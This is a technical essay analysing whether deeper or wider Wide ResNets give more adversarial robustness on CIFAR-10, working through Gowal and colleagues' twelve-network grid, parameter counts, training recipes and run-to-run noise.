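# Depth versus width when scaling adversarially trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10

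## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and the two ways to enlarge a Wide ResNet

Adversarial training helps image classifiers resist small changes to their inputs that an attacker has chosen to cause errors. A network that labels ordinary photographs almost perfectly will usually mislabel them after such changes, even when the changes are too slight for a person to notice. Adversarial training attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. The method works better on larger networks. A network can be enlarged by adding layers, which makes it deeper, or by adding channels to each layer, which makes it wider.

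In October 2020, Gowal, Qin and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that "for identical parameter count, deeper models can perform better". Their largest network, with 70 layers and 16 times the base width, then became the usual architecture of record-setting models. Those models also had better training recipes and often more data, so their scores alone do not show how much the depth helped.

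### Attack, training and measurement

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as dogs, frogs and deer. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000, so one percentage point of test accuracy is 100 images. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack.

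In the standard setting, the attacker can change each colour value of a pixel by at most 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, written as ε = 8/255. This is about 3% of the range, small enough that the true label should stay the same.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the training problem the form that later work kept. For network weights θ, an image x with label y, a perturbation δ and a loss L that grows as the prediction gets worse, the aim is to

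minimise over θ: E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches for the worst permitted perturbation of each image. The outer part adjusts the weights so that even this worst case does little damage. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a network of useful size, so training relies on projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random permitted perturbation and repeats one step:

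δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to δ), −ε, +ε )

Each attack step moves every colour value by a fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the loss, then cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. Gowal and colleagues took ten steps with α = 2/255. Plain adversarial training then needs ten forward and backward passes to build the attack and one more to update the weights, so a training step takes roughly eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one.

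Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy considerably. Mądry and colleagues' wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training but only 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network had 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

Later recipes changed the loss and the way of choosing the final weights. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses separate loss terms for clean accuracy and robustness, which plain adversarial training combines in one. The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the clean image. The second is β times the amount an attacker can shift the predicted class probabilities by perturbing the image, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. A larger β increases robustness but somewhat reduces clean accuracy.

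Weight averaging keeps a second copy, θ′, of the network's weights θ. After every training step, it sets θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ, with τ close to 1. When training ends, the averaged copy serves as the final network.

Both recipes are subject to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on the test images peaks and then falls while robust accuracy on the training images keeps improving. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) report in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that the 2017 network scored 46% on attacked test images but nearly 100% on attacked training images. Longer training does not solve the problem. When Gowal and colleagues doubled the training time of their baseline from 200 to 400 passes through the data, its robust accuracy dropped by 0.64 points. Researchers usually monitor accuracy on a held-out validation set and keep the weights from the peak. Averaging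 the weights makes the peak easier to hit, since the averaged weights stayed near their best for about 25 passes.

Measured robustness depends on the attack used. An attack can fail on an image even when a successful perturbation exists, so every reported robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. For example, the most robust network of Uesato and colleagues kept 63.65% accuracy under a simple 20-step attack, 61.10% under a longer PGD attack with restarts, and 56.30% under MultiTargeted, which tries to push each image towards every wrong class in turn. This seven-point spread is larger than most differences between architectures.

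*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, introduced a public leaderboard that compares robust classifiers under one fixed test, AutoAttack. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images the classifier still gets right after the earlier ones. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, and one works without gradients. The leaderboard excludes classifiers that randomise their output, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop for each input, because such designs often make attacks fail without making the classifier more robust. Gowal and colleagues mostly report a mixture of AutoAttack's PGD components and MultiTargeted, abbreviated AA+MT. The two tests agree closely. A network by Rice and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 53.42% under AutoAttack and 53.38% under AA+MT,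 and one by Carmon and colleagues has 59.53% and 59.47%.

### The parts of a Wide ResNet

Nearly all of these networks are Wide ResNets, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis designed for ordinary image classification in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016). A residual network is a stack of blocks, each of which computes a correction F(x) to its input x and outputs x + F(x). The path that carries x around the correction, called the shortcut, makes it possible to train very deep stacks.

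A Wide ResNet begins with one convolution that turns the three colour channels into 16. Three stages follow, each with n blocks of two 3×3 convolutions. The stages have 16k, 32k and 64k channels, where k is the width multiplier, and their feature maps are 32×32, 16×16 and 8×8. The network then averages each channel over the final 8×8 grid and passes the results to a small linear classifier.

In the name WRN-d-k, d is the depth and k is the width multiplier. With n blocks per stage, the blocks contain 6n convolutions. The network also has one convolution at the input and three 1×1 convolutions on the shortcuts where the number of channels changes, so d = 6n + 4 and n = (d − 4)/6. Depth therefore changes in steps of six, so a 28-layer network has four blocks per stage, a 46-layer network has seven, and a 70-layer network has eleven.

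The network's size can be calculated by counting its weights. A 3×3 convolution with *a* input channels and *b* output channels has 9*ab* weights. In the second and third stages, the first block has half as many input channels as output channels, and it has a 1×1 shortcut. All later blocks in a stage have the same structure.

| Stage | Channels | Grid | Weights in first block | Weights in each further block |
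|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16k | 32×32 | 2,304k² | 4,608k² |
| 2 | 32k | 16×16 | 14,336k² | 18,432k² |
| 3 | 64k | 8×8 | 57,344k² | 73,728k² |

The first blocks add up to 73,984k² and each further set of three blocks to 96,768k², which gives

N ≈ k² × (73,984 + 96,768 × (n − 1))

The formula omits the input layer, the classifier, the normalisation layers and one convolution that starts from only 16 channels. Their combined size grows with k, not k², and is about 50,000 weights for WRN-28-10. For that network (n = 4, k = 10), the formula gives 36.4 million weights, and Zagoruyko and Komodakis list 36.5 million. For WRN-70-16 (n = 11, k = 16), it gives 266.7 million, and Gowal and colleagues list 267 million. For WRN-34-20, it gives 184 million and they list 186 million, a negligible difference.

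The number of weights grows with the square of the width because widening the layers gives each convolution more input channels as well as more output channels. An extra block adds only its own weights and leaves the existing blocks unchanged. To double the weights of WRN-28-10, a designer can raise the width multiplier from 10 to about 14 or the depth from 28 to about 52. WRN-70-16 is 7.3 times as large as WRN-28-10, with width contributing a factor of 2.56 and depth a factor of 2.86.

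The number of multiplications grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, but only because the three stages grow together. A convolution applies each of its weights once at every position of its output grid. From one stage to the next, the weights of a full block quadruple while the grid positions fall to a quarter, so a full block needs about 4.7 million × k² multiplications in any stage. Adding one block to each stage, or raising k in all of them, keeps the ratio of multiplications to weights nearly constant. The ratio is about 143 for WRN-28-10 and about 145 for WRN-70-16.

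If the stages grew unevenly, the number of weights and the amount of computation would no longer increase in proportion. Each weight in the first stage is applied at 1,024 positions and each weight in the third at 64, so adding blocks only to the first stage would add few weights but a lot of computation.

| Network | Blocks per stage | Weights (millions) | Multiplications per image (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
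| WRN-28-10 | 4 | 36.4 | 5.2 |
| WRN-34-10 | 5 | 46.1 | 6.6 |
| WRN-106-8 | 17 | 103.8 | 15.1 |
| WRN-28-20 | 4 | 145.7 | 20.9 |
| WRN-46-15 | 7 | 147.3 | 21.3 |
| WRN-34-20 | 5 | 184.4 | 26.5 |
| WRN-70-16 | 11 | 266.7 | 38.7 |

### A matched pair

Gowal and colleagues supported their remark about depth by comparing WRN-46-15 with WRN-28-20, and the deeper network was ahead by somewhat under one point of robust accuracy. WRN-46-15 has 225 × (73,984 + 6 × 96,768), or 147.3 million, weights, and WRN-28-20 has 400 × (73,984 + 3 × 96,768), or 145.7 million. The deeper network has 1% more weights and does 2% more arithmetic, so the comparison changes the network's shape while keeping its size nearly constant, which is rare in this literature.

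Two networks that do the same amount of arithmetic can take different times to run. A layer cannot start until the previous one has finished, and the signal passes through 43 convolutions in sequence in WRN-46-15, against 25 in WRN-28-20 (the shortcut convolutions run alongside). Each convolution in WRN-46-15 is also smaller, which leaves a parallel processor partly idle. In an extreme case, Zagoruyko and Komodakis found that WRN-40-4 trained eight times faster than a thin residual network of 1,001 layers with a similar number of weights (10.2 million against 8.9 million). In adversarial training, any such delay recurs at every step of the attack.

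The effect seems to be mild between 28 and 46 layers. Gowal and colleagues, who trained on 32 Google TPU cores, report roughly the same training time for both networks, about five hours. Layers with a width multiplier of 15 are presumably still large enough to keep such hardware busy. These times are for training in large batches, so they don't establish how long either network would take to process a single image.

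### Habits and beliefs before October 2020

The standing advice to prefer width came from ordinary training. Zagoruyko and Komodakis argued against the trend of making residual networks as thin as possible and hundreds of layers deep. They suspected that the shortcuts that made such depth trainable also made much of it useless, because the training signal can flow around a block, so nothing forces the block to learn anything. Their results were consistent with this. At the same batch size, the thin 1,001-layer network misclassified 4.92% of the CIFAR-10 test images, WRN-40-4 misclassified 4.53%, and WRN-28-10, which has more weights than either, misclassified 4.00%.

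Their experiments also include two networks of moderate depth and nearly equal size, WRN-40-8 with 35.7 million weights and WRN-28-10 with 36.5 million. In ordinary training, the shallower, wider WRN-28-10 had an error of 4.17%, compared with 4.66% for WRN-40-8. Even WRN-22-8, with half the weights of WRN-40-8, had a lower error of 4.38%.

A 40-layer network could still perform well. The best CIFAR-10 result in "Wide Residual Networks", an error of 3.8%, came from a WRN-40-10 trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. But a reader in 2016 had good reason to think that beyond about 28 layers, extra weights should be used to make the network wider rather than deeper.

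The preference carried over to adversarial training, partly by accident. Mądry and colleagues gave a geometric argument that robustness needs capacity. A robust classifier has to separate the small boxes of permitted perturbations around the data points, which takes a boundary that bends more than one separating only the points themselves. In their experiments, the worst-case loss fell as networks grew, and networks that were too small predicted one class for every input when trained against a strong attack.

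All of that growth was in width. For handwritten digits, they repeatedly doubled the number of filters and the size of the fully connected layer. For CIFAR-10, they made a residual network ten times wider, with 160, 320 and 640 channels in its three stages. The experiments showed that size helps, but not whether depth would have helped as much, since the number of layers never changed.

Gowal and colleagues observed that by 2020 most work on CIFAR-10 robustness still used networks of tenfold width, either WRN-34-10 or WRN-28-10, and that anyone who wanted a larger network tended to choose WRN-34-20. Going from WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-20 quadruples the weights without adding a layer.

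Uesato and colleagues were the exception in making their network deeper rather than wider. After they added 200,000 images from a large web collection to the CIFAR-10 training set, their network underfitted, with low robust accuracy even on the training images. So they kept the width multiplier at 8 and increased the depth from 34 layers to 70 and then 106. Robust accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack rose from 53.35% to 55.04% and then 56.30%. At 34 layers, their method and extra images had improved on the released TRADES model by only 0.77 points, so most of the gain behind their new record came from the larger networks.

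The gain of 2.95 points may not have come from depth, because the parameter count grew too. By the formula above, the three networks have about 30, 67 and 104 million weights, so the gain accompanied 1.8 doublings of the parameter count, or roughly 1.6 points per doubling. The natural control would have been a WRN-34-15, which has as many weights as the 106-layer network, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

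Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, adversarially trained residual networks of up to 638 layers on ImageNet, a much larger dataset than CIFAR-10. Robustness kept improving substantially as they added layers, whereas in ordinary training, adding layers to an already deep network, such as one with 152, raised accuracy only marginally.

There were hints that extra depth might still help in adversarial training, even though it had stopped helping in ordinary training. But in the adversarial runs that suggested this, the deeper networks were also bigger, and Gowal and colleagues knew of no controlled experiment on CIFAR-10 that had varied both the depth and the width of Wide ResNets.

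## The controlled comparison of twelve networks

Gowal and colleagues crossed four depths (28, 34, 40 and 46 layers) with three width multipliers (10, 15 and 20) and trained the resulting twelve networks in two settings, on CIFAR-10 alone and with 500,000 external images added. Their text discusses only one pair of these networks, but readers can also use the full table of results to estimate the average gain from depth and how much of it could be due to chance.

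### One recipe for every shape

Every network was trained on images attacked with ten-step PGD, in a deliberately simple setup that used the ordinary classification loss instead of TRADES and no weight averaging. The activation function was ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. The learning rate fell in steps, and training lasted 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 alone and 400 with external images.

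The external images came from a set that Carmon and colleagues had selected from 80 Million Tiny Images. These images had no labels, so a classifier labeled them. Each training batch was half CIFAR-10 images and half external images, which gave each CIFAR-10 image ten times the weight of an external one.

Gowal and colleagues stopped training early to counter robust overfitting. They trained each network twice per setting and kept the run with the higher robust accuracy on the validation images. The robust accuracies below come from AA+MT.

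The weights in this table follow from the formula for Wide ResNets, and the accuracies are those that Gowal and colleagues published.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Clean, CIFAR-10 only (%) | Robust, CIFAR-10 only (%) | Clean, with external images (%) | Robust, with external images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.4 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| WRN-28-15 | 82.0 | 86.91 | 51.79 | 91.71 | 59.81 |
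| WRN-28-20 | 145.7 | 86.87 | 51.78 | 91.63 | 59.90 |
| WRN-34-10 | 46.1 | 86.42 | 51.18 | 91.45 | 58.52 |
| WRN-34-15 | 103.7 | 86.40 | 51.12 | 91.84 | 59.61 |
| WRN-34-20 | 184.4 | 87.32 | 52.91 | 92.14 | 60.90 |
| WRN-40-10 | 55.8 | 86.27 | 51.89 | 91.47 | 59.47 |
| WRN-40-15 | 125.5 | 86.94 | 52.18 | 91.66 | 60.44 |
| WRN-40-20 | 223.1 | 86.62 | 53.19 | 91.98 | 60.97 |
| WRN-46-10 | 65.5 | 85.98 | 52.02 | 91.71 | 59.40 |
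| WRN-46-15 | 147.3 | 86.73 | 52.74 | 91.78 | 60.56 |
| WRN-46-20 | 261.8 | 87.22 | 53.24 | 92.08 | 61.14 |

The largest network has 7.2 times as many weights as the smallest, yet its robust accuracy is only 2.44 points higher on CIFAR-10 alone and 2.73 points higher with external images. The external data helped much more, raising each network by between 7.3 and 8.5 points. Even the smallest network trained with external images was five points ahead of the largest trained without them. (The settings also differed in batch size and training time, so the data may not account for the whole difference.)

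### The matched pair and its neighbours

In the matched pair, WRN-46-15 had a robust accuracy of 52.74% when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and WRN-28-20 had 51.78%, a gap of 0.96 points. With external images, the gap was 0.66 points (60.56% against 59.90%).

The deeper network had nearly the same clean accuracy, 0.14 points lower on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.15 points higher with external images.

This is the only pair of networks in the grid within 10% of each other in size, so it was not chosen from many matched pairs for its favourable result. Three looser comparisons are also informative, because in each the deeper network is smaller.

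| Deeper network | Wider network | Weights of the deeper, relative to the wider | Lead of the deeper, CIFAR-10 only (points) | Lead of the deeper, with external images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-46-15 | WRN-28-20 | +1% | +0.96 | +0.66 |
| WRN-40-15 | WRN-28-20 | −14% | +0.40 | +0.54 |
| WRN-46-10 | WRN-28-15 | −20% | +0.23 | −0.41 |
| WRN-46-15 | WRN-34-20 | −20% | −0.17 | −0.34 |

WRN-40-15 outperformed WRN-28-20 in both settings despite having 20 million fewer weights. WRN-46-10 and WRN-28-15 each did better in one setting, and WRN-34-20 outperformed WRN-46-15 in both.

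The wider networks had more weights in these three comparisons. Extra width added roughly 0.65 to 0.9 points per doubling of the weights, as the next calculation shows, so a network that is 20% smaller should lose 0.2 to 0.3 points from size alone. After allowing for this, WRN-46-15 and WRN-34-20 are about level. In the grid, 46 layers clearly beat 28, but there is no sign that 46 layers beat 34 at a width multiplier of 15 to 20.

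WRN-28-20 is the wider network in both comparisons that the deeper network won outright, and it looks weak for its size. On CIFAR-10 alone, it scored 0.01 points less than WRN-28-15, which has 64 million fewer weights. Adding one block to each stage of WRN-28-20 makes WRN-34-20 and raised robust accuracy by 1.13 points, the largest gain from any single step in depth in that setting. Widening a 28-layer network past a multiplier of 15 may stop helping, or both training runs of WRN-28-20 may have come out slightly low by chance, in which case the headline gap is too large.

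### Gains per parameter doubling

Averages over the whole grid depend less on any one network. Comparing depth and width this way requires a common unit, since going from 28 to 46 layers adds far fewer parameters than going from width 10 to width 20. The natural unit is a doubling of the parameter count.

Going from 28 to 46 layers multiplies the number of weights by 1.80 at any width, which is 0.85 doublings (log₂ 1.80). Going from width 10 to width 20 multiplies it by four at any depth, which is two doublings. The table below applies these figures to the published robust accuracies. Gowal and colleagues did not publish the averages in it.

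| | CIFAR-10 only | With external images |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from 28 to 46 layers, at widths 10, 15 and 20 | 1.22, 0.95, 1.46 | 0.99, 0.75, 1.24 |
| Mean gain from depth | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| Gain from depth per doubling (mean ÷ 0.85) | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Gain from width 10 to 20, at 28, 34, 40 and 46 layers | 0.98, 1.73, 1.30, 1.22 | 1.49, 2.38, 1.50, 1.74 |
| Mean gain from width | 1.31 | 1.78 |
| Gain from width per doubling (mean ÷ 2) | 0.65 | 0.9 |

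Widening raised robust accuracy more in total than deepening, but it used four times the weights. Per doubling, deepening raised it about twice as much as widening on CIFAR-10 alone and about a third more with external images. All seven gains in each setting were positive, so both deepening and widening helped throughout the grid.

The advantage of depth over width was 0.3 points per doubling with external images, compared with 0.8 without them. In relative terms, most of that change came from width, which helped more with the extra data. A wider network may have capacity that it can use for the extra images but not on CIFAR-10 alone, though the grid doesn't test this explanation. If the pattern is real, an estimate made on CIFAR-10 alone would overstate the benefit of depth for networks trained on much more data.

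The averages also give a second estimate of the matched gap. Going from WRN-28-20 to WRN-46-15 adds 0.85 doublings through depth and removes 0.83 through width. On CIFAR-10 alone the expected gain is

1.21 − 0.83 × 0.65 ≈ 0.67 points

and with external images it is

0.99 − 0.83 × 0.89 ≈ 0.25 points

The observed gaps were 0.96 and 0.66. This fits the suspicion that WRN-28-20 did worse than networks of its shape usually do. It also suggests that the typical advantage of depth at this size is closer to two-thirds of a point without external images and a quarter of a point with them.

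Neither is large compared with other effects in the same study. Gowal and colleagues gained 1.11 points with WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 alone by replacing the plain loss with TRADES, though clean accuracy fell somewhat. Deepening that network to 46 layers gained 1.22 points and required 80% more computation.

### How much could be luck

Two training runs with identical settings produce different networks because the initial weights, the order of the images and the random crops and flips differ. Gowal and colleagues measured this variation by training their smallest network, WRN-28-10, ten times in each of two settings. Robust accuracy was 50.80 ± 0.23% on CIFAR-10 alone and 58.41 ± 0.25% with external images. On CIFAR-10 alone, clean accuracy varied much more, with a standard deviation of 1.20 points. The other eleven networks have clean accuracies between 85.98% and 87.32% in that setting, a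 range hardly wider than one standard deviation, so those figures cannot be used to rank shapes.

Very little of the spread in robust accuracy comes from the attack. AutoAttack uses random starting points, but Croce and colleagues repeated it with four random seeds on four classifiers and got nearly identical results. The networks differ between training runs. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports similar variation for a smaller network, ResNet-18. Five runs of plain adversarial training gave robust accuracies between 52.28% and 52.80% under a 100-step PGD attack, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points.

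Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, explained where such variation comes from in ordinary training. He trained the same small residual networks on CIFAR-10 up to 60,000 times and found that, after long training, whether a run misclassifies one test image says almost nothing about whether it will misclassify another. If image i is misclassified in a share eᵢ of the runs, then the variance of test accuracy over n images is

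(1/n²) × Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

Images that every run gets right or every run gets wrong add nothing to this sum, so the variation comes from borderline images. For his longest training, the formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149.

If the formula carries over to adversarial training, robust accuracy should be noisier than clean accuracy, because a robust accuracy near 50% leaves room for many more borderline images than a clean accuracy of 94%. A spread of 0.23 points is 23 images, about the spread in the number of heads from 2,100 tosses of a fair coin. Jordan's 0.15 points corresponds to roughly 900 tosses.

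The headline gap is a difference between two networks' scores, which vary independently, so its standard deviation is √2 times that of one score. If the larger networks vary as much as WRN-28-10, this is 0.33 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.35 with external images. The gap of 0.96 points is then 2.9 standard deviations and the gap of 0.66 is 1.9. Dividing the gaps by the single-network standard deviations, 0.23 and 0.25, would give 4.2 and 2.6, but would ignore the variation in the wider network's score.

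Keeping the better of two runs has little effect on this. If the validation images identified the better run perfectly, the selected run would be 0.56 standard deviations, or about 0.13 points, above average. The real gain is probably smaller, because luck on one set of images seldom carries over to another. When Jordan divided the test set in half, the best quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Both networks in the matched pair also went through the same selection, so any gain should roughly cancel out.

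Jordan's result does not hold for short training, after which his runs did differ in real quality. With four epochs, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, whereas independent errors would have produced 0.22. Adversarial training with early stopping also ends before the network has converged, so some of its runs may really be better than others.

The weakest part of the estimate is its assumption about network size, because nobody trained the larger networks in the grid ten times and their run-to-run noise is unknown. A year later, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), which has the same lead author, also reported ten runs of WRN-28-10. It used a different recipe, with TRADES, weight averaging and another activation function, and the result was 54.44 ± 0.39%. Noise can evidently grow by two-thirds even when depth and width stay the same. If each network had a standard deviation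 of 0.39 points, the 0.96-point gap would be only 1.7 times the standard deviation of the difference between two networks.

Some networks in the grid also break the trend. WRN-34-15 is deeper than WRN-28-15 and has 27% more weights, yet its robust accuracy was 0.67 points lower on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.20 points lower with external images. On CIFAR-10 alone, it even fell slightly behind WRN-34-10. It is hard to see why 34 layers would be a bad choice at this width when 28 and 40 are fine, so the lower accuracy is probably due to chance. If so, two runs were not enough to prevent an error similar in size to the headline gap.

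The grid offers a rough check on noise in the larger networks if we assume that robust accuracy rises by one fixed amount for every doubling through depth and another for every doubling through width. The best fit to all twelve networks gives 1.5 points for depth and 0.6 for width on CIFAR-10 alone, and 1.3 and 0.9 with external images, close to the averages above. The standard deviation around the fit is 0.37 points on CIFAR-10 alone, where WRN-34-15 accounts for more than half of the squared deviation, and 0.26 points with external images.

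That scatter includes noise and any real departure from the simple rule, so it probably overstates the noise somewhat. It can still replace the WRN-28-10 figures as a cautious estimate.

| Assumed standard deviation of one network | Setting | Headline gap (points) | Gap in standard deviations of a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23, ten runs of WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10 only | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| 0.37, scatter around the fit | CIFAR-10 only | 0.96 | 1.8 |
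| 0.25, ten runs of WRN-28-10 | With external images | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| 0.26, scatter around the fit | With external images | 0.66 | 1.8 |

The matched pair alone is only suggestive. The deeper network did better twice, in separate training runs, which makes pure luck less plausible.

The evidence that depth helps more than width is stronger on CIFAR-10 alone than with external images. On CIFAR-10 alone, depth had an average advantage of 0.78 points per doubling, with a standard error of 0.24 if all networks vary like WRN-28-10, or about 0.4 if the scatter around the fit is the better guide. With external images, the advantage was 0.29 points with a standard error of about 0.26, which is compatible with no advantage. The evidence that depth and width each help is much stronger, since their average gains are several times their standard errors in both settings.

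### Where the grid flattens

The gain from extra layers varied with depth. Averaged over the three widths, robust accuracy with training on CIFAR-10 alone rose by 0.28 points from 28 to 34 layers, 0.68 from 34 to 40 and 0.25 from 40 to 46. With external images, the gains were 0.30, 0.62 and 0.07. WRN-34-15 performed poorly, which lowers the average at 34 layers and partly explains why the first gain is small and the second large. It does not explain the small last gain.

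The gains from added depth shrank first in the widest networks. Going from WRN-40-20 to WRN-46-20 added 39 million weights but only 0.05 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.17 with external images. At the average rate for depth, that much growth should have added about 0.3 points in either setting. From WRN-34-20 to WRN-46-20, the gains were 0.33 and 0.24 points, or about 0.65 and 0.5 per doubling of the weights. At this width, adding layers beyond 34 gained no more than adding channels did on average.

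This could be the start of a plateau or noise. A shortfall of 0.1 to 0.3 points is within the error of a single comparison, and WRN-46-15 was still 0.56 points ahead of WRN-40-15 on CIFAR-10 alone. Twelve networks with two runs each are enough to establish that depth helped between 28 and 46 layers, but not to find the depth at which it stops helping.

A general ceiling near 46 layers is unlikely, because Xie and Yuille gained 2.4 points of robustness on ImageNet by going from 152 layers to 338. They interpreted this as underfitting, meaning that even a 152-layer network was too small for the attacked images. CIFAR-10 is far smaller than ImageNet, and robust overfitting is a constant problem on it, so extra depth may stop helping much sooner there.

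### How far the grid reaches

The deepest network in the grid has 46 layers, so the grid doesn't directly measure what 70 layers contributed to WRN-70-16, the network Gowal and colleagues used for their final models. They also trained that network with a different recipe, which included TRADES, weight averaging and a new activation function.

WRN-70-16 would have been a good control for WRN-46-20, since it has 266.7 million weights to the other's 261.8 million, a difference of 2%. Training it with the plain recipe would have produced a second matched pair, nearly twice the size of the first. If the average gains per doubling held for this pair, WRN-70-16 would be ahead by about 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 0.2 with external images. But this assumes that added depth keeps helping at its average rate for another 24 layers, and the last step in the grid is a reason to doubt that.

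The grid also has no network with a width multiplier below 10. WRN-46-10 is the narrowest network relative to its depth, so the grid doesn't show how far one can trade width for depth before the layers become too narrow. The 106-layer network of Uesato and colleagues, with a multiplier of 8, is both deeper and narrower than any network in the grid.

Using one recipe for all shapes keeps the comparison clean, but that recipe may suit some sizes better than others. Gowal and colleagues found that, with external images, lowering the learning rate in steps worked better for WRN-28-10 than lowering it along a cosine curve (58.41% against 57.87%). When they later assembled their final recipe, the cosine curve worked better for networks larger than WRN-28-10. The larger networks in the grid were trained with steps, so they may have been somewhat more robust with the cosine curve. Both networks of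 the matched pair are about four times the size of WRN-28-10, so it isn't obvious which of them the cosine curve would have helped more.

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) later also found deep, narrow networks more robust than wide, shallow ones at equal computation. Still, the grid doesn't establish that depth is always the better use of extra weights. Gowal and colleagues claimed only that deeper models "can perform better", which one matched pair is enough to support.

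## WideResNet-70-16 before generated data

Gowal and colleagues chose WRN-70-16 for their final models, which set records with and without external images. Comparing it with smaller networks trained with the same recipe gives an estimate of the effect of size, but the effect of depth alone is much harder to isolate.

### The final recipe

The final models used TRADES instead of the plain loss, weight averaging with a decay of 0.995 per 1,024 training images, and the SiLU activation function instead of ReLU. SiLU, defined as x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is close to ReLU for large inputs but curves smoothly around zero.

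The rest of the recipe depended on the data. On CIFAR-10 alone, Gowal and colleagues raised the batch size from 128 to 512. With external images, they changed the mix in each batch from equal parts to three CIFAR-10 images for every seven external ones, so each CIFAR-10 image counted 4.3 times as much as an external one instead of ten times. They also selected a new set of 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, using a different classifier from the one Carmon and colleagues used, and lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, which added 0.24 points for WRN-70-16.

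They tested most of these changes one at a time on WRN-28-10. The gains below are relative to the plain recipe, which gave 50.80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 alone and 58.41% with external images.

| Change to the plain recipe | Gain, CIFAR-10 only (points) | Gain, with external images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| Weight averaging, decay 0.995 | +1.30 | +0.73 |
| SiLU | +0.60 | +1.13 |
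| Batch size 512 instead of 128 | +0.88 | not applicable |
| 3:7 ratio | not applicable | +0.95 |
| New selection of external images | not applicable | +0.71 |
| Sum | +3.89 | +4.56 |

These figures come from the detailed results tables. For CIFAR-10 alone, the text instead gives 0.8 points for SiLU and 1.41 points for weight averaging. The 1.41 figure matches the table's result for a decay of 0.999. Every gain is at least 2.6 times the run-to-run standard deviation of WRN-28-10, so none is likely to be pure luck.

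The gains are nearly additive. With external images, adding them gives a predicted robust accuracy of 62.97% for WRN-28-10, and the full recipe reached 62.76%. On CIFAR-10 alone, the prediction is 54.69%. The 2020 study has no full-recipe result for WRN-28-10 in that setting, but a slightly different version of the recipe reached 54.44% the following year.

A large network did not make up for a poor choice of loss. Gowal and colleagues also trained a WRN-70-16 with external images and MART, a loss that treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones. Its accuracy was 71.08% under a 20-step PGD attack but only 60.63% under AA+MT, two points lower than that of WRN-28-10 with the final recipe.

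### Recipe and size in the 2020 records

Both previous records came from networks smaller than WRN-70-16, and Gowal and colleagues trained networks of those sizes with their own recipe. The gain from the recipe is the difference in accuracy between each old record and their network of the same size, and the rest of the improvement comes from moving to WRN-70-16. All accuracies in the table are under AutoAttack.

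| | CIFAR-10 only | With external images |
|---|---|---|
| Previous record | 53.74% (WRN-34-20) | 59.53% (WRN-28-10) |
| Same size, final recipe | 56.86% | 62.80% |
| WRN-70-16, final recipe | 57.20% | 65.88% |
| Gain from the recipe (points) | +3.12 | +3.27 |
| Gain from size (points) | +0.34 | +3.08 |
| Total gain (points) | +3.46 | +6.35 |

Size accounts for a tenth of the improvement on CIFAR-10 alone and almost half of it with external images. Most of this difference arises because the two settings compare WRN-70-16 with different smaller networks. It has only 1.45 times as many weights as WRN-34-20, the smaller network used for CIFAR-10 alone, but 7.3 times as many as WRN-28-10, the one used with external images. Per doubling of the weights, the gain was about 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 alone and 1.1 with external images.

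The new selection of images complicates the second split. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-70-16 reached 65.87% under AA+MT with the new images and 65.06% with Carmon and colleagues' original ones. They presumably trained WRN-28-10 on the new images too, though their results table doesn't specify this. If they trained it on the original images, the gain from size alone was about 2.3 points.

WRN-70-16's lead on CIFAR-10 alone also depends on which network it is compared with. In the same month, Wu and colleagues reported 56.17% for a WRN-34-10 trained by perturbing its weights as well as the input images. WRN-70-16 was only 1.03 points ahead, despite having almost six times as many weights.

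### Depth and width change together

Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 adds 42 layers and makes every layer 60% wider. At the average rates of gain in the twelve-network grid, the extra depth would add about 1.8 points with external images and the extra width about 1.2. The total of 3.0 is close to the observed 3.08, so the benefit of size apparently did not fall sharply between 46 and 70 layers. But this doesn't confirm the split between depth and width, because a smaller gain from depth and a larger one from width would fit the total equally well.

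The step from WRN-34-20 to WRN-70-16 is more informative because it more than doubles the number of layers while reducing the width multiplier. A gain here can't come from greater width, but it could come from greater size, since WRN-70-16 has about 45% more weights. Gowal and colleagues did not report results for a WRN-34-24, which would have nearly the same number of weights as WRN-70-16 (266 million against 267 million).

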